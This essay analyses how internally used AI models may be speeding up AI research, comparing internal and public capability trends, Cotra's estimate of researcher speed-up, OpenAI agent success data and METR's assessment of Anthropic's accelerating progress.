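5. Staff switch to the new model, which helps them more than the old one did.

AI companies describe parts of this loop themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* quotes Amodei saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". The paper adds that a company can give an internal model powers that no customer gets, such as permission to change experimental code and launch training runs.

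OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how much its researchers use coding agents, AI models that carry out programming tasks on their own. Before June 2026, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In January the agents mostly wrote code, but their use for monitoring training runs and giving technical help had since grown a lot. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

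A company could run the loop just as fast without ever releasing its best models, provided it could still pay for its chips, because general release isn't a step in the loop. A longer release delay therefore means the public sees progress later, but it doesn't slow the progress itself.

### A worked example

Suppose research speed depends only on the score of the best internal model. The internal frontier starts at 160 and rises by 15 points a year, and research speed doubles with every 30 points gained:

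I′(t) = 15 × 2^((I(t) − 160)/30)

With t in years, the solution is:

I′(t) = 15 / (1 − 0.347t)

The number 0.347 is 15 × ln 2 / 30. If the same rule also held in the months before the start, and the release delay is always six months, the two frontiers develop like this:

| Years | Internal frontier | Internal slope | Public frontier | Public slope | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 15 | 153.1 | 13 | 7 |
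| 0.5 | 168.2 | 18 | 160.0 | 15 | 8 |
| 1 | 178.4 | 23 | 168.2 | 18 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 191.8 | 31 | 178.4 | 23 | 13 |
| 2 | 211.1 | 49 | 191.8 | 31 | 19 |

The first 30 points take 17 months, the next 30 take half as long, and so on. After 2.9 years the formula gives an infinite slope. This is the hyperbola that Epoch AI included among its candidate curves. No real trend can follow it to the end, because something that AI doesn't speed up will eventually limit progress. The doubling every 30 points is only an illustration.

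The public columns repeat the internal ones six months later. When the public frontier reaches 178.4, it is rising by 23 points a year, as the internal frontier was at that score. The public slope is therefore accurate for a given capability level, but it is lower than the current internal slope, by 21% after one year and 36% after two.

Plotting slope against score, instead of score against date, gives the same curve for public models as for internal ones. An analyst could therefore use public data to find that progress doubles in speed every 30 points. If the analyst also knew the delay, they could work out where the internal frontier stands today.

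A straight line through recent public models does much worse. Suppose an outside forecaster at the end of the first year knows about the six-month delay and extends the public slope of 18 to the end of the second year. They would forecast 195 for the internal frontier, 16 points too low. Someone inside the company who extended the internal slope of 23 would forecast 201, 10 points too low, so most of the outsider's error comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

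A growing delay can cancel a single bend, and it can even make this acceleration look like a slowdown. If the delay rises from six months to twelve during the second year, the public frontier gains about 15 points in the first year and only 10 in the second, while annual internal progress rises from 18 points to 33.

### Rivals that have only public models

A hypothetical competitor has the same staff and chips as the leader but starts 20 points behind, at 140. Its own models are weaker than the best public one, so its researchers use the leader's public models. They therefore work at the speed the leader had six months earlier, and the gap grows from 20 points to 23 after one year and 32 after two. If they had access to the leader's internal models, they would work at the leader's speed and the gap would stay at 20 points.

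The example leaves out copying, which helps followers catch up, and it also leaves out money. The Rundown AI argues that AI companies gain an advantage from using new models before outsiders can, and from spending enough to make them part of everyday research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), guesses that the companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. With a difference that large, outsiders would be at a disadvantage even if companies released every model immediately.

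Having an internal model doesn't guarantee a lead, though. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), an essay from early April, raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models were better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, outside researchers using Claude could have gained more from AI than OpenAI's own staff.

### Why the effect takes months

A new model speeds up research only after a delay, because staff have to learn what it can do, build tools around it and change how they divide up their work. Experiments also take time, and many improvements can only be added to a model at the start of its training.

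Suppose a model takes four months to noticeably speed up research, its successor then takes three months to train, and the company holds the successor for four more months before releasing it. The public would first see the effect 11 months after the company began using the older model internally, and detecting a bend in the capability trend would take longer.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify in the model to human research rather than help from AI, because the models available at the time were of an earlier, weaker generation. Any acceleration that Mythos itself caused would appear in its successors.

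A lag also weakens the loop. In the worked example, suppose research speed depends on the best internal model of six months earlier, and progress was a steady 15 points a year until the start. The internal slope is then about 22 points a year after one year and 36 after two, compared with 23 and 49 without the lag. It also never becomes infinite, because progress in any six-month period depends only on models that existed before that period began.

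### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

The strength of the real feedback loop depends on how much AI speeds up the researchers. In November 2026, Cotra estimated this speedup by working backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

The calculation treats AI progress as growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic has called such gains compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that a model reaches the same capability with half the computing power. Cotra's argument has three steps:

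1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. Compute multipliers must then grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With experiment compute unchanged, discovering improvements 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
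3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about 10.

A tenfold speed-up here means every researcher does ten days of work, including thinking and reading, in one day. This is a much larger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people seldom produce ten times as much per hour as one. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

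The first step depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. If that share is s, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as normal to double the overall pace of progress. That is 3 times as fast for a share of one half and 2.5 times for two thirds, which matches Cotra's range.

The second step matters more. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must speed up by a factor of 6 if labour and compute count equally, 4 if labour counts for two thirds of the result, and 16 if it counts for one third. Nobody has measured these weights well enough to choose between them.

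The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gives an estimated overall speed-up of at least 1.5. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, an overall factor of 1.5 requires labour to speed up only about threefold in the first two steps, compared with sixfold for a factor of 2. AI may also not account for all of the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR tentatively puts AI's share at about 80%.

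### Estimates from below, and what staff report

*My picture of the present in AI* works in the other direction, from engineers' productivity to overall progress, and gets much smaller numbers. It estimates that by April 2026 AI tools had made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, up from 1.4 at the start of the year, but had made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for only part of progress, perhaps 60 to 80%.

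Cotra's formula is consistent with this if we treat engineering as all of research labour. A labour speed-up of 1.6 makes algorithms improve 1.26 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The two estimates therefore differ mainly on how much faster researchers work. Both could be right only if the labour speed-up at Anthropic grew about sixfold between April and November.

That would be an extraordinary rise, but forecasters have tended to guess low. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The essay appeared just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its author later changed some of these views.

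Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models speed them up by about 12x. That is close to 10x, but the two numbers may measure different things. People asked how much AI speeds them up naturally estimate how much longer their current work would take without it. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, that estimate might have been from 3x to 20x in April, even though the true productivity gain was 1.6x.

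The reason is that people change what they work on. They take on more of the tasks that AI makes easy, including some that weren't worth doing before and others that they lacked the skill to do. A researcher who spends an afternoon having an agent build an elaborate display of results may have saved two weeks of work, but nobody would have spent two weeks on it. The essay suggests it is better to ask how much faster you would have to work without AI to be just as happy as you are with it. It also notes that AI-written code tends to be sloppier and that engineers understand it less well, which causes problems later.

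METR criticised an earlier staff survey for similar reasons in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had weaker models and less practice than Anthropic's staff have now, so the trial doesn't show that today's speed-up is imaginary.

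### What OpenAI's agents complete unaided

OpenAI has tried to measure success directly. Its researchers give agents real tasks, and an AI classifier judges the outcomes and estimates how long each task would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results that OpenAI published in November, for tasks that agents completed without human help:

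| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models.

A simple calculation relates these figures to Cotra's. If all research consisted of tasks of two to four hours, and agents did 46% of them without using any human time, people would have to do only 54% of the work and could complete 1.9 times as much research in the same time. In March the factor would have been 1.3. Agents would have to complete 90% of the work unaided for the factor to reach 10.

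The true figure could be higher, since agents also save time on tasks where people have to step in, and they can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. But the calculation may also be too generous, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output in OpenAI's September report.

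The data show that AI can start speeding up its own development long before it does all the work. In its review, METR faulted Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that this acceleration could be substantial before full automation.

Other measures of activity have risen faster than success rates. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By that measure, the median researcher used more than $600 a day in mid-August, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top figure in November at $23,000. These figures measure research inputs rather than output. If research speed doubled every month along with usage, OpenAI would be making a year's progress in days by the following summer.

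To estimate engineers' output, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change in the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, individual contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. No one can do that by hand, so some engineers are clearly much faster on some days, though the method doesn't show whether the extra code was worth writing.

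OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures do. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had many more chips than in 2025, and it has not separated the effect of the chips from that of its models.

### Task lengths on real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside the two companies with the length that the same models' ECI scores imply on METR's scale. The benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

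Naam also compares the companies' figures with an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Real research tasks are often vaguer than automatically marked benchmark tasks and depend on a large body of existing code, so there is good reason to expect shorter time horizons on them. *My picture of the present in AI* credits AI with some months-long projects that are easy to check, but it guessed that Anthropic's best internal model matched the company's engineers only on tasks of up to about five hours.

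But a constant factor of 33 would affect only the level of the trend, not its doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's two task bands allow a rough check. Place each band at its middle on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw an S-shaped curve like METR's through the two success rates:

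| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon has hardly moved, as Naam found, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's four. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the same success rates can support a fast or a slow trend, depending on which horizon is used.

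The slow growth at 80% may partly reflect the tasks. If 15% of them are impossible as written, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's researchers have also been delegating harder work as agents improve, which can hold down the success rate even at a fixed task length. Naam responds to the objection about impossible tasks and to the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

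Which time horizon matters for the feedback loop depends on how hard it is to check the agent's work. A researcher who can quickly tell whether an experiment ran properly gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. If a hidden mistake could ruin a training run that takes months, even an 80% success rate is too low.

### Limits from computing power and harder ideas

Faster researchers still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Cotra's square-root rule accounts for this only in part. With experiment compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes discovery 3.2 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast, and the speedup has no upper limit. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and the chips are already fully busy, extra labour adds almost nothing except better choices about which experiments to run.

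In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present a model in which algorithms improve because companies invest in computing power. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, time horizons that had doubled every four months would double every eight. The model rules out a runaway loop driven by software alone.

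But that derivation assumed steady growth. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the proportional rule no longer holds for Anthropic.

Restricting a single model may not free up chips used for research either. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but teams offset about 85% of the fall by shifting computing power to other models. A company that temporarily stops using its best model can continue its research, though perhaps less productively.

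The last limit is that ideas become harder to find. In the worked example, research speed doubles with every 30 points. Suppose the work needed for each further point doubles every 60 points, even after allowing for new staff and chips. Progress then doubles in speed only every 60 points. After two years the internal slope is 23 points a year instead of 49, the public slope is 20, and the capability gap is 11 points instead of 19. If the work needed doubles every 30 points, it cancels the help from better models. The internal trend then stays straight at 15 points a year even as researchers work faster, and the public slope is again correct if the release delay is constant.

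## What changed when unreleased Anthropic models were added to the trend

If unreleased models speed up research, a company's internal trend should steepen before the public trend does. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which scores its unreleased models on its own capability index. In autumn 2026, METR added some of those scores to Anthropic's trend line.

### The spring 2026 estimates

Anthropic's index, the AECI, follows Epoch AI's method but combines public benchmarks with internal ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Slope ratios have no units, so they are easier to compare across the two indexes.

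Until spring 2026, Anthropic's best models lay close to a straight line. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected organisations, scored well above it. Anthropic fitted one line up to an earlier model and another from that model onwards, with two choices of breakpoint:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (AECI points a year) | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
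| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by ten weeks more than doubles the ratio. The earlier slope hardly changes, so the difference comes almost entirely from the later line. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, that line depends on a single newer model, Mythos Preview, and covers only two months.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, far below 67.4. Over such a short interval, small differences in scores, dates or fitting method change the slope a lot. The ratio of 4.28 therefore shows that Mythos Preview was a big step, but it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic could keep improving its models. The ratio of 1.86 is more informative because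 it covers more than four months and one more model, though it too depends heavily on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, or five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model that anyone could use, was about 1.0 point above it (less than one month ahead), which is within the margin of error.

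A chart of general releases would therefore have shown steady progress in April. A rough calculation shows how much the choice of model matters. Assume that Opus 4.5 was exactly on the old line, that the 5.8 points apply to the April announcement, and that Fable 5, the Mythos-class model Anthropic released in June, scored the same as Mythos Preview. Drawing a straight line from Opus 4.5 to each later model gives:

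| Later model | Date on the chart | Points above the old line | Slope since Opus 4.5 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mid-April, general release | 1.0 | 16 | 1.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, limited release | 5.8 | 29 | 2.2 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June, general release | 3.5 | 20 | 1.5 |

In April, including or excluding a single model could determine whether Anthropic's rate of progress appeared to have doubled or hardly changed. The public got a model of the same class two months later, but the earlier trend line had risen by then, so the apparent acceleration was smaller.

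The ratio for Mythos Preview is higher here than Anthropic's 1.86, mainly because the earlier slope is 13.6 instead of 15.5. The later slope is nearly the same. Revising the older part of the trend can therefore move an acceleration estimate across a threshold of 2 without any new evidence of faster progress.

Opus 4.7 may have come out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research. It was released only about seven weeks after staff first used Mythos, and a new model can take months to affect its successors, so Opus 4.7's position near the old line is weak evidence against a speedup. Anthropic's slope ratio also excludes Opus 4.7, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not set a company record.

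### METR's assessment

By autumn, newer models were available to test the trend. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

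*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The scores for these models are therefore Anthropic's own. METR could ask researchers what the scores meant, but it couldn't rerun the benchmarks.

Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more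 than would be ideal".

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only tasks with clear goals and results that are easy to grade.

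The public evidence is a chart of AECI scores. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) gives the newer slope as 29 points a year, which makes the older one about 15. These figures are almost the same as Anthropic's spring estimates with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

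The assumption matters because the index estimates a model's capability from the difficulty of the tasks it can do. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, the models that solve them should score higher, and recent progress is faster than the index shows. With the same benchmark results, the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.3 if the part of the scale above Anthropic's October 2025 frontier should be a fifth longer, and falls to 1.5 if it should be a fifth shorter.

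### Which date each model gets

Unreleased models have no release date, so according to Brinsa, METR plotted each one by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This can be later than first internal use, because a small group may get a model before everyone else.

The fit is reliable only if released and unreleased models are dated the same way. If METR plotted released models at their public launch, the unreleased models would appear too early by comparison. Most of the unreleased models are at the recent end of the chart, so this would make the latest slope too steep.

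Even a small mismatch in how released and unreleased models are dated would change the fitted slope ratio. Suppose Anthropic's true ratio is 1.7. After the breakpoint, the chart has four released models, three months apart, followed by two unreleased ones, one month and three months after the last release. If the analyst plots the unreleased models on the day staff got them, but the released ones six weeks after staff got them, the fitted ratio is 1.9. Six weeks is how long Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it.

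The chart offers some evidence that the mismatch is small. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models, labelled Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models. This would be an odd coincidence if METR had dated one group by launch and the other by staff access. dprkay attributes the matching dates to each pair being different versions of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

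If METR used the date of staff access for every model, the slope doesn't have this error. However, it measures progress inside Anthropic, so it isn't directly comparable with a trend based on public release dates.

### How much the unreleased models changed the slope

Before METR published its assessment, the latest slope ratio was about 1.7, from Anthropic's system card for a model in Haiku, the company's smallest line. Mowshowitz attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the newer internal models. With an earlier slope of 15 points a year, that increase raises the later slope from about 26 to 29 points a year. A forecast based on the lower slope would be 3 points too low after a year, or between five and six weeks of progress.

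That change is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, or with the effect of METR's assumption about task difficulty. The unreleased models may not explain all of it, because Anthropic and METR made the two estimates separately, and differences in method or dates could account for part of the change. The lower figure also may not be a fit to public models alone, since Anthropic had included Mythos Preview in its earlier estimates. Isolating the effect would require fitting the same chart twice by the same method, with and without the unreleased models.

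The newer models were more useful for determining the shape of the trend. In April, it was unclear whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, after which progress would continue at the old rate, or an early point on a steeper line. Data from later models can distinguish these cases, because later models would stay the same distance above the old trend after a one-off jump but move further above it on a steeper line.

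The next table compares three possibilities, all starting from an old slope of 15 points a year. Two of them include a 6-point jump six months after October 2025. The figures are AECI points above the old trend.

| Months after October 2025 | Jump, then 15 points a year | No jump, 29 points a year | Jump, then 25 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 14 | 11 |

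If AECI scores are about as uncertain as public ECI scores, a frontier model's score could be off by 3 points either way. In April it was impossible to tell a jump from a steeper slope. By October the scores they predicted differed by 8 points, so a few newer models could make a pure jump unlikely. Brinsa reports that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

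The unreleased models changed the best estimate of the slope slightly, but because they were new, they gave METR earlier evidence that the faster pace would last. A public chart would show the same divergence once Anthropic released equally capable models.

In April, by contrast, adding a single unreleased model raised the ratio from about 1.2 to about 2. Unreleased models can change a slope a lot soon after a breakpoint, when few or no models from the faster period are public. By autumn the line after the breakpoint covered a year, and each new model had less influence on it.

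### A jump, a steeper slope or both

Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He had doubted this view but considered it a valid argument when only public models were counted. Wildeford, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, goes further and argues that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included.

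Wildeford's version is too strong. Anthropic's ratio was already about 1.7 before METR's assessment, and Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration in public data from the whole industry. The unreleased models support the more limited claim that Anthropic's faster pace continued after Mythos Preview.

There is also some public evidence against a pure jump. According to dprkay, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, is close to the trend line for the Mythos models, which rises 27 to 29 points a year. If it were on that line, it would be about 6 points higher than a jump followed by the old slope would predict. One model isn't enough to settle the question, but an outsider could have found this evidence without Anthropic's internal scores.

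dprkay argues for a compromise between a jump and a steeper slope. Using Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways, dprkay fitted a line to the largest models available at each time, first Opus and then Mythos, and left out the mid-sized Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well.

Mythos could explain this version. It was a new, larger class of model, so it could have raised the frontier as soon as it arrived, and its use inside Anthropic could then have sped up research. But dprkay doubts that research would speed up so soon. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, the ratio is 1.69.

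A jump followed by a steeper slope has the same form as the separate lines Epoch AI fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models. A new kind of model, or a much larger one, can plausibly change the level and the slope at once.

The difference between dprkay's fit and METR's is hard to see in the data so far. In the last table, a jump followed by growth of 25 points a year is only 3 points below steady growth of 29 points a year at twelve months. After another year, the gap grows to 7 points, or about three months of progress at the faster rate. A pure jump would leave the frontier 22 points below the steady line.

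dprkay first took METR's confidence that training compute did not drive the acceleration as a reason to reject a jump, but then suggested that it might apply only to the change in slope. A single large training run could raise one model well above the trend without changing how fast compute grows over the long run. If Mythos Preview used the amount of compute that the trend predicted, an alternative explanation is that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less than predicted.

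The slope also depends on which model family is included. When dprkay left out Mythos models, the recent Opus models improved by 34.8 points a year, which is faster than the Mythos line. In April, Opus 4.7 was about 5 points lower than Mythos Preview relative to the old trend. At these rates, the Opus models would catch up in about eight or nine months, so one of the slopes has to change before long.

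dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have used distillation to transfer abilities from Mythos to the smaller Opus models. If so, a chart of Opus models would rise unusually fast while they caught up with a model that already existed. The public line can be too steep for the same reason, when a company first keeps a large model internal and then brings its abilities to cheaper public models. An analyst who extrapolated that catch-up would overestimate the pace at which the internal frontier is moving.

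dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached roughly double only recently. On this view there isn't one new slope, because the trend keeps getting steeper. dprkay also acknowledges that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

Reasoning training could also explain the break in late 2025, without AI speeding up research. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later than in OpenAI's, as nostalgebraist observed, so reasoning training may have reached its full effect later at Anthropic. Epoch AI's slope for reasoning models is more than twice its slope for other models, so a late shift to reasoning training could produce much of a ratio of 1.9.

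That explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It explains what happened in autumn 2026 less well, since METR attributes that mainly to AI. A late gain from reasoning training should change the slope once, after which the line stays straight or flattens, whereas the line should keep steepening if better models keep speeding up research. One year of data after the breakpoint is too little to distinguish a single change of slope from a gradual one.

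### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain. The estimate is a judgment based partly on the redacted evidence. The slope of the AECI isn't enough to confirm it, because the slope would look the same if a company doubled its pace by hiring more researchers or discovering a better training method.

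Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. In Brinsa's account, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. dprkay writes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and that another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

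In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Their figure includes only the part they attribute to AI, so it differs from the earlier slope ratio of about 1.7, which compares Anthropic's progress before and after a date, whatever the cause.

Their forecasts show how much can depend on such an estimate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. After METR's report, the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, they all expected AI to surpass the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless companies slow down substantially. If AI accounts for a smaller share of the acceleration than METR guesses, part of that change was a mistake, even if the measured slope is correct.

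Anthropic had published its own estimate in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the company's risk report, AI had sped up internal research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed. METR read a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just below 2x. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but in the private version Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x.

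METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's wording is better because the uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than the 0.03 difference between 1.97 and 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because a model can pass a threshold for accelerating research without being capable of causing a catastrophe.

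Cotra, who calculated researchers' speed-up starting from METR's doubling, read the assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

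### From one company to the industry

The slope ratio fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, so Anthropic's ratio can't simply be applied to the industry. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

If Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, the ratio of its recent slope to its earlier slope is too high. With a recent slope of 29 points a year, the ratio would be 1.4 if the earlier slope were about 21 instead of 15. A slow period before late 2025 could also have raised the ratio by making a return to normal progress look like an acceleration.

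If rivals tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, their older scores may have been too high. Adding those models would then raise the earlier slope, and the ratio of 1.4 would underestimate the later acceleration. In that case, Anthropic's own line might reflect real progress better. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

The industry figure may also be too low because it lacks other companies' unreleased models. METR got its internal data from Anthropic, so the chart presumably includes only released models from other companies. If those companies' internal progress had also sped up recently, their public models would not yet show the full change.

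Scores from the best public models suggest that the industry's progress sped up less than Anthropic's. The record on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro, October 2025) to 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). That is about 17 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since September 2024. A slope between two models is rough and could miss recent internal progress, but it doesn't suggest that the rate of public progress doubled.

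Mythos was less exceptional by the industry's standards. A line that starts at GPT-5's score and rises by 14 points a year would reach 161.7 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, less than a point higher. The same score would be almost 5 points above the line if plotted at 24 February, when Anthropic first used Mythos Preview. The size of the apparent jump depends on both the date and the trend used for comparison.

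Todd made a similar point in the spring, noting that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Todd suggested that Anthropic's index, the AECI, might contain more coding tasks and tasks for AI agents. If Anthropic improved fastest in those areas, the AECI would rise faster than an index with a broader mix.

Anthropic was also catching up. No Anthropic model set a public ECI record between August 2025 and April 2026, but Fable 5 took the lead in June. A company that overtakes the frontier has to improve faster than the frontier for a while. Part of Anthropic's steeper slope may therefore come from catching up with OpenAI and Google, and that part can't continue once it has caught up.

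Anthropic's data are still strong evidence that one leading company's internal progress can accelerate before anyone can tell from public models how long the faster pace will last. The data don't show how long OpenAI or Google hold their models before release, or whether progress inside those companies has also doubled. To find out, an evaluator would need scores for their unreleased models and the dates staff got access to those models, both measured the same way as for released models.
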